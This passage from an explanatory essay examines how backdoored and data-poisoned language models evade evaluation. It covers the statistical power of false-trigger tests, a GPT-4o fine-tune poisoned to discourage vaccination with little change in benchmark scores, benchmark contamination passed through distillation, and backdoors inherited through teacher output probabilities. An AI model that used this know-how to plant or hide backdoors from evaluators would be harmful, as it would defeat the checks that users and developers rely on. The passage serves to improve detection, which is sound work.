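A rate of 0.1% would still mean a thousand harmful replies if people sent the model a million such requests.

If the misbehaviour is confined to one kind of request, the test is even less likely to detect it. Each of the ten categories has only 30 prompts, and seeing no failures in 30 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% in that category. Running the test three times, as De Muri and colleagues did, adds no new prompts.

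A clean model may also misbehave sometimes, and then the evaluator has to detect an increase. If the clean model misbehaves on 1% of prompts, as Llama 2 does, a test of 300 prompts per model has an 80% chance of detecting a backdoored model only if that model misbehaves on about 5% or more. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with the same probability would take about 2,300 prompts per model.

Tests can be larger when they use ordinary questions. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports false activations on 5,000 general queries for three backdoored models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters. The rates ranged from 0.1% to 1.2% (roughly 5 to 60 queries), depending on the model and the trigger. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 1%. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) also uses MT-Bench and finds that its backdoored models score close to their clean baselines, but a fault that appears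 once in a thousand replies would barely change an average score.

### A low false trigger rate can belong to the backdoored model

The false trigger rate needs a clean baseline, just as accuracy does. De Muri and colleagues also built their own backdoored teachers from Llama 3.1 8B. The clean version gave harmful replies to 10.0% of the prompts. One backdoored version did so for 3.1% without the trigger and 99.0% with it, so a user who picked the model with the lower rate without the trigger would pick the backdoored one. That model was safer than the clean one without the trigger because its training data included many refusals of harmful requests.

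The same thing happened to the students. One distilled from this teacher on ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations, gave harmful replies to 2.2% of prompts without the trigger and 7.8% with it, so the trigger more than tripled its rate. The control student's rate was 9.0% without the trigger, and a reader who compared only that figure with the 7.8% would conclude that the backdoor had disappeared.

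A student can also have a much higher false trigger rate than its teacher. In an experiment with Qwen2.5, the rate was 4.3% for the backdoored teacher and 45.3% for its student. The paper gives no control student for Qwen, so ordinary fine-tuning may have weakened the student's refusals. On Llama 3.1, distilling a clean teacher on mathematics problems produced a student with a rate of 20%, twice the teacher's.

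*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) instead starts from a compliance rate of zero, by testing models on 100 harmful prompts that they had all refused before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on poisoned data, a Llama model with about a billion parameters complied with fewer than 15% of the prompts without the trigger and about 80% with it. The rate without the trigger varied more when there were few poisoned examples, so a single run is a poor guide to it in that case.

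An evaluator can measure a false trigger rate without knowing the trigger, but has to know the planted behaviour. Compliance with harmful requests is an obvious behaviour to test for. De Muri and colleagues also planted a habit of answering in French, which a user might not think to count. She would probably notice it, though, whereas subtly bad advice on one topic would be harder to spot.

### Clean-input results for larger models

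Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, planted advice of that kind in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on patient notes paired with responses that discouraged vaccination. The resulting model recommended vaccines for 20.4% of patients, compared with 99.5% for a model fine-tuned on clean responses. This behaviour needed no secret phrase, so it is poisoning without the usual trigger, and it appeared in most of the relevant cases. Even so, three medical benchmarks changed little:

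| Benchmark | Clean fine-tune | Poisoned fine-tune | Fall (points) | Standard error of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81.93% | 78.87% | 3.06 | 1.58 |
| MedMCQA | 73.58% | 69.88% | 3.70 | 0.99 |
| PubMedQA | 64.30% | 62.30% | 2.00 | 2.16 |

The vaccine-poisoned model's fall on MedMCQA is 3.7 standard errors and unlikely to be chance, although Yang and colleagues describe the performance of the clean and poisoned models as similar. Its score is also below the range of their three clean fine-tunes, each for a different medical task, which scored between 72.4% and 73.6%. On PubMedQA, the clean fine-tunes ranged from 61.6% to 67.7%, so a two-point fall there is not evidence of damage. A model they had poisoned to order unnecessary tests scored higher than its clean counterpart on all three benchmarks. An evaluator with the clean fine-tune could have noticed the damage from the vaccine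 poisoning on MedMCQA, but would have learned far more by asking the model a few questions about vaccines.

Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to the original on eight benchmarks. The changes in score ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 0.6. When they reran the original model on one of these benchmarks, LogiQA, it scored 1.5 points above its published result, so who runs the test can change the score more than the backdoor did. The comparison slightly favors the attack, because the model had another 995 steps of clean training after the poisoned ones, and clean training gradually weakens the backdoor.

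Smaller tests can miss much larger losses. *BadEngram* (2026) reports that a clean model answered 87 of 100 factual questions correctly and a backdoored model answered 84, and calls the gap normal sampling noise. That is right, but the standard error of the difference is about five points if the two sets of answers are independent, so the result is also compatible with a true loss of 11 points.

### Benchmark scores that rise

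A backdoored model can also score higher than the model it came from. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, fine-tuned two small models on poisoned data and tested them on an unmodified MMLU. Qwen2.5 3B rose from 61.32% to 63.60% and Gemma 3 4B from 55.48% to 59.08%, while their triggers worked 95.8% and 100% of the time, respectively. The baselines are the models before any fine-tuning, so practice on similar questions may explain the gains, and fine-tuning on clean data might have raised the scores more. Each result comes from one run. A developer who tracked only MMLU would still have counted both models as improvements.

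A student can get a better test score from its teacher without seeing any test questions. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, including the 198 they later used as the test. They distilled the teachers into four students in two ways. In sequence distillation, the student trains on text the teacher has written, while in the other method, described earlier, it learns from the teacher's output probabilities. The students' training material, which contained no GPQA text, was either answers to 3,000 general questions or 3,000 lists of numbers that the teacher had continued.

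All four students scored higher after sequence distillation, even when they trained on number lists. The average gain was 3.2 points with number lists and 4.8 points with answers to general questions. For one student, Qwen3-0.6B, Mansurov and colleagues also ran a control with a teacher that had not trained on the benchmark. The table gives this student's scores with sequence distillation, along with results for ARC-Challenge.

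| Benchmark and training text | Before distillation | Clean teacher | Benchmark-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, number lists | 26.26% | 28.28% | 29.80% |
| GPQA, general answers | 26.26% | 26.26% | 31.31% |
| ARC-Challenge, number lists | 50.00% | 47.44% | 56.31% |
| ARC-Challenge, general answers | 50.00% | 49.23% | 57.25% |

The GPQA evidence is weak. Each question has four options, so a student that guessed would score 25%. With number lists, the benchmark-trained teacher's student beat the control by 1.52 points, or three questions. With general answers, it beat the control by ten questions. The standard error of these differences is about 4.5 points.

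The ARC results are much stronger. On the test's 1,172 questions, the student beat the control by 8 to 9 points, about four standard errors. But the ARC teacher had trained on separate practice questions, so this gain reflects skill at the task rather than leaked answers. Together, the results show that training a teacher on a benchmark can raise its student's score through unrelated text, and suggest that leaked test questions can do the same. A user therefore can't take a student's good score as proof of general ability without knowing what its teacher trained on, and searching the student's own training data for test questions would find nothing.

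Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger and distilled them into the same four students. The rates below are averages over the students and four triggers.

| Model | Refusals on triggered prompts |
|---|---|
| Backdoored teachers | 99.6% |
| Students before distillation | 2.2% |
| After training on number lists | 2.1% |
| After training on general answers | 1.3% |
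| After learning output probabilities on number lists | 9.9% |
| After learning output probabilities on general answers | 31.0% |

Students trained on the teacher's probabilities picked up the backdoor, while those trained on its generated text did not. In one student trained on probabilities, the trigger produced refusals 85.5% of the time. The researchers think this is because training on a benchmark shifts a teacher's probabilities almost everywhere, while a backdoor changes its text only when the trigger is present. Text records only the token chosen at each step, but the full probabilities can also show that a refusal has become slightly more likely, even when the teacher doesn't refuse. Most of these results come from a single training run.

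Students that learned their teachers' probabilities on general answers also inherited a small rise in false triggers. They refused 3.7% of prompts without a trigger, up from 0.9% before distillation and about the same as their teachers.

These rates depend on how the evaluator recognises a refusal. Mansurov and colleagues first counted only replies that contained the exact sentence the teachers had learned. The students refused in their own words, so this count gave every student an attack success rate of zero, even the one that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts. The researchers then switched to a language model as the judge and agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts they checked by hand.
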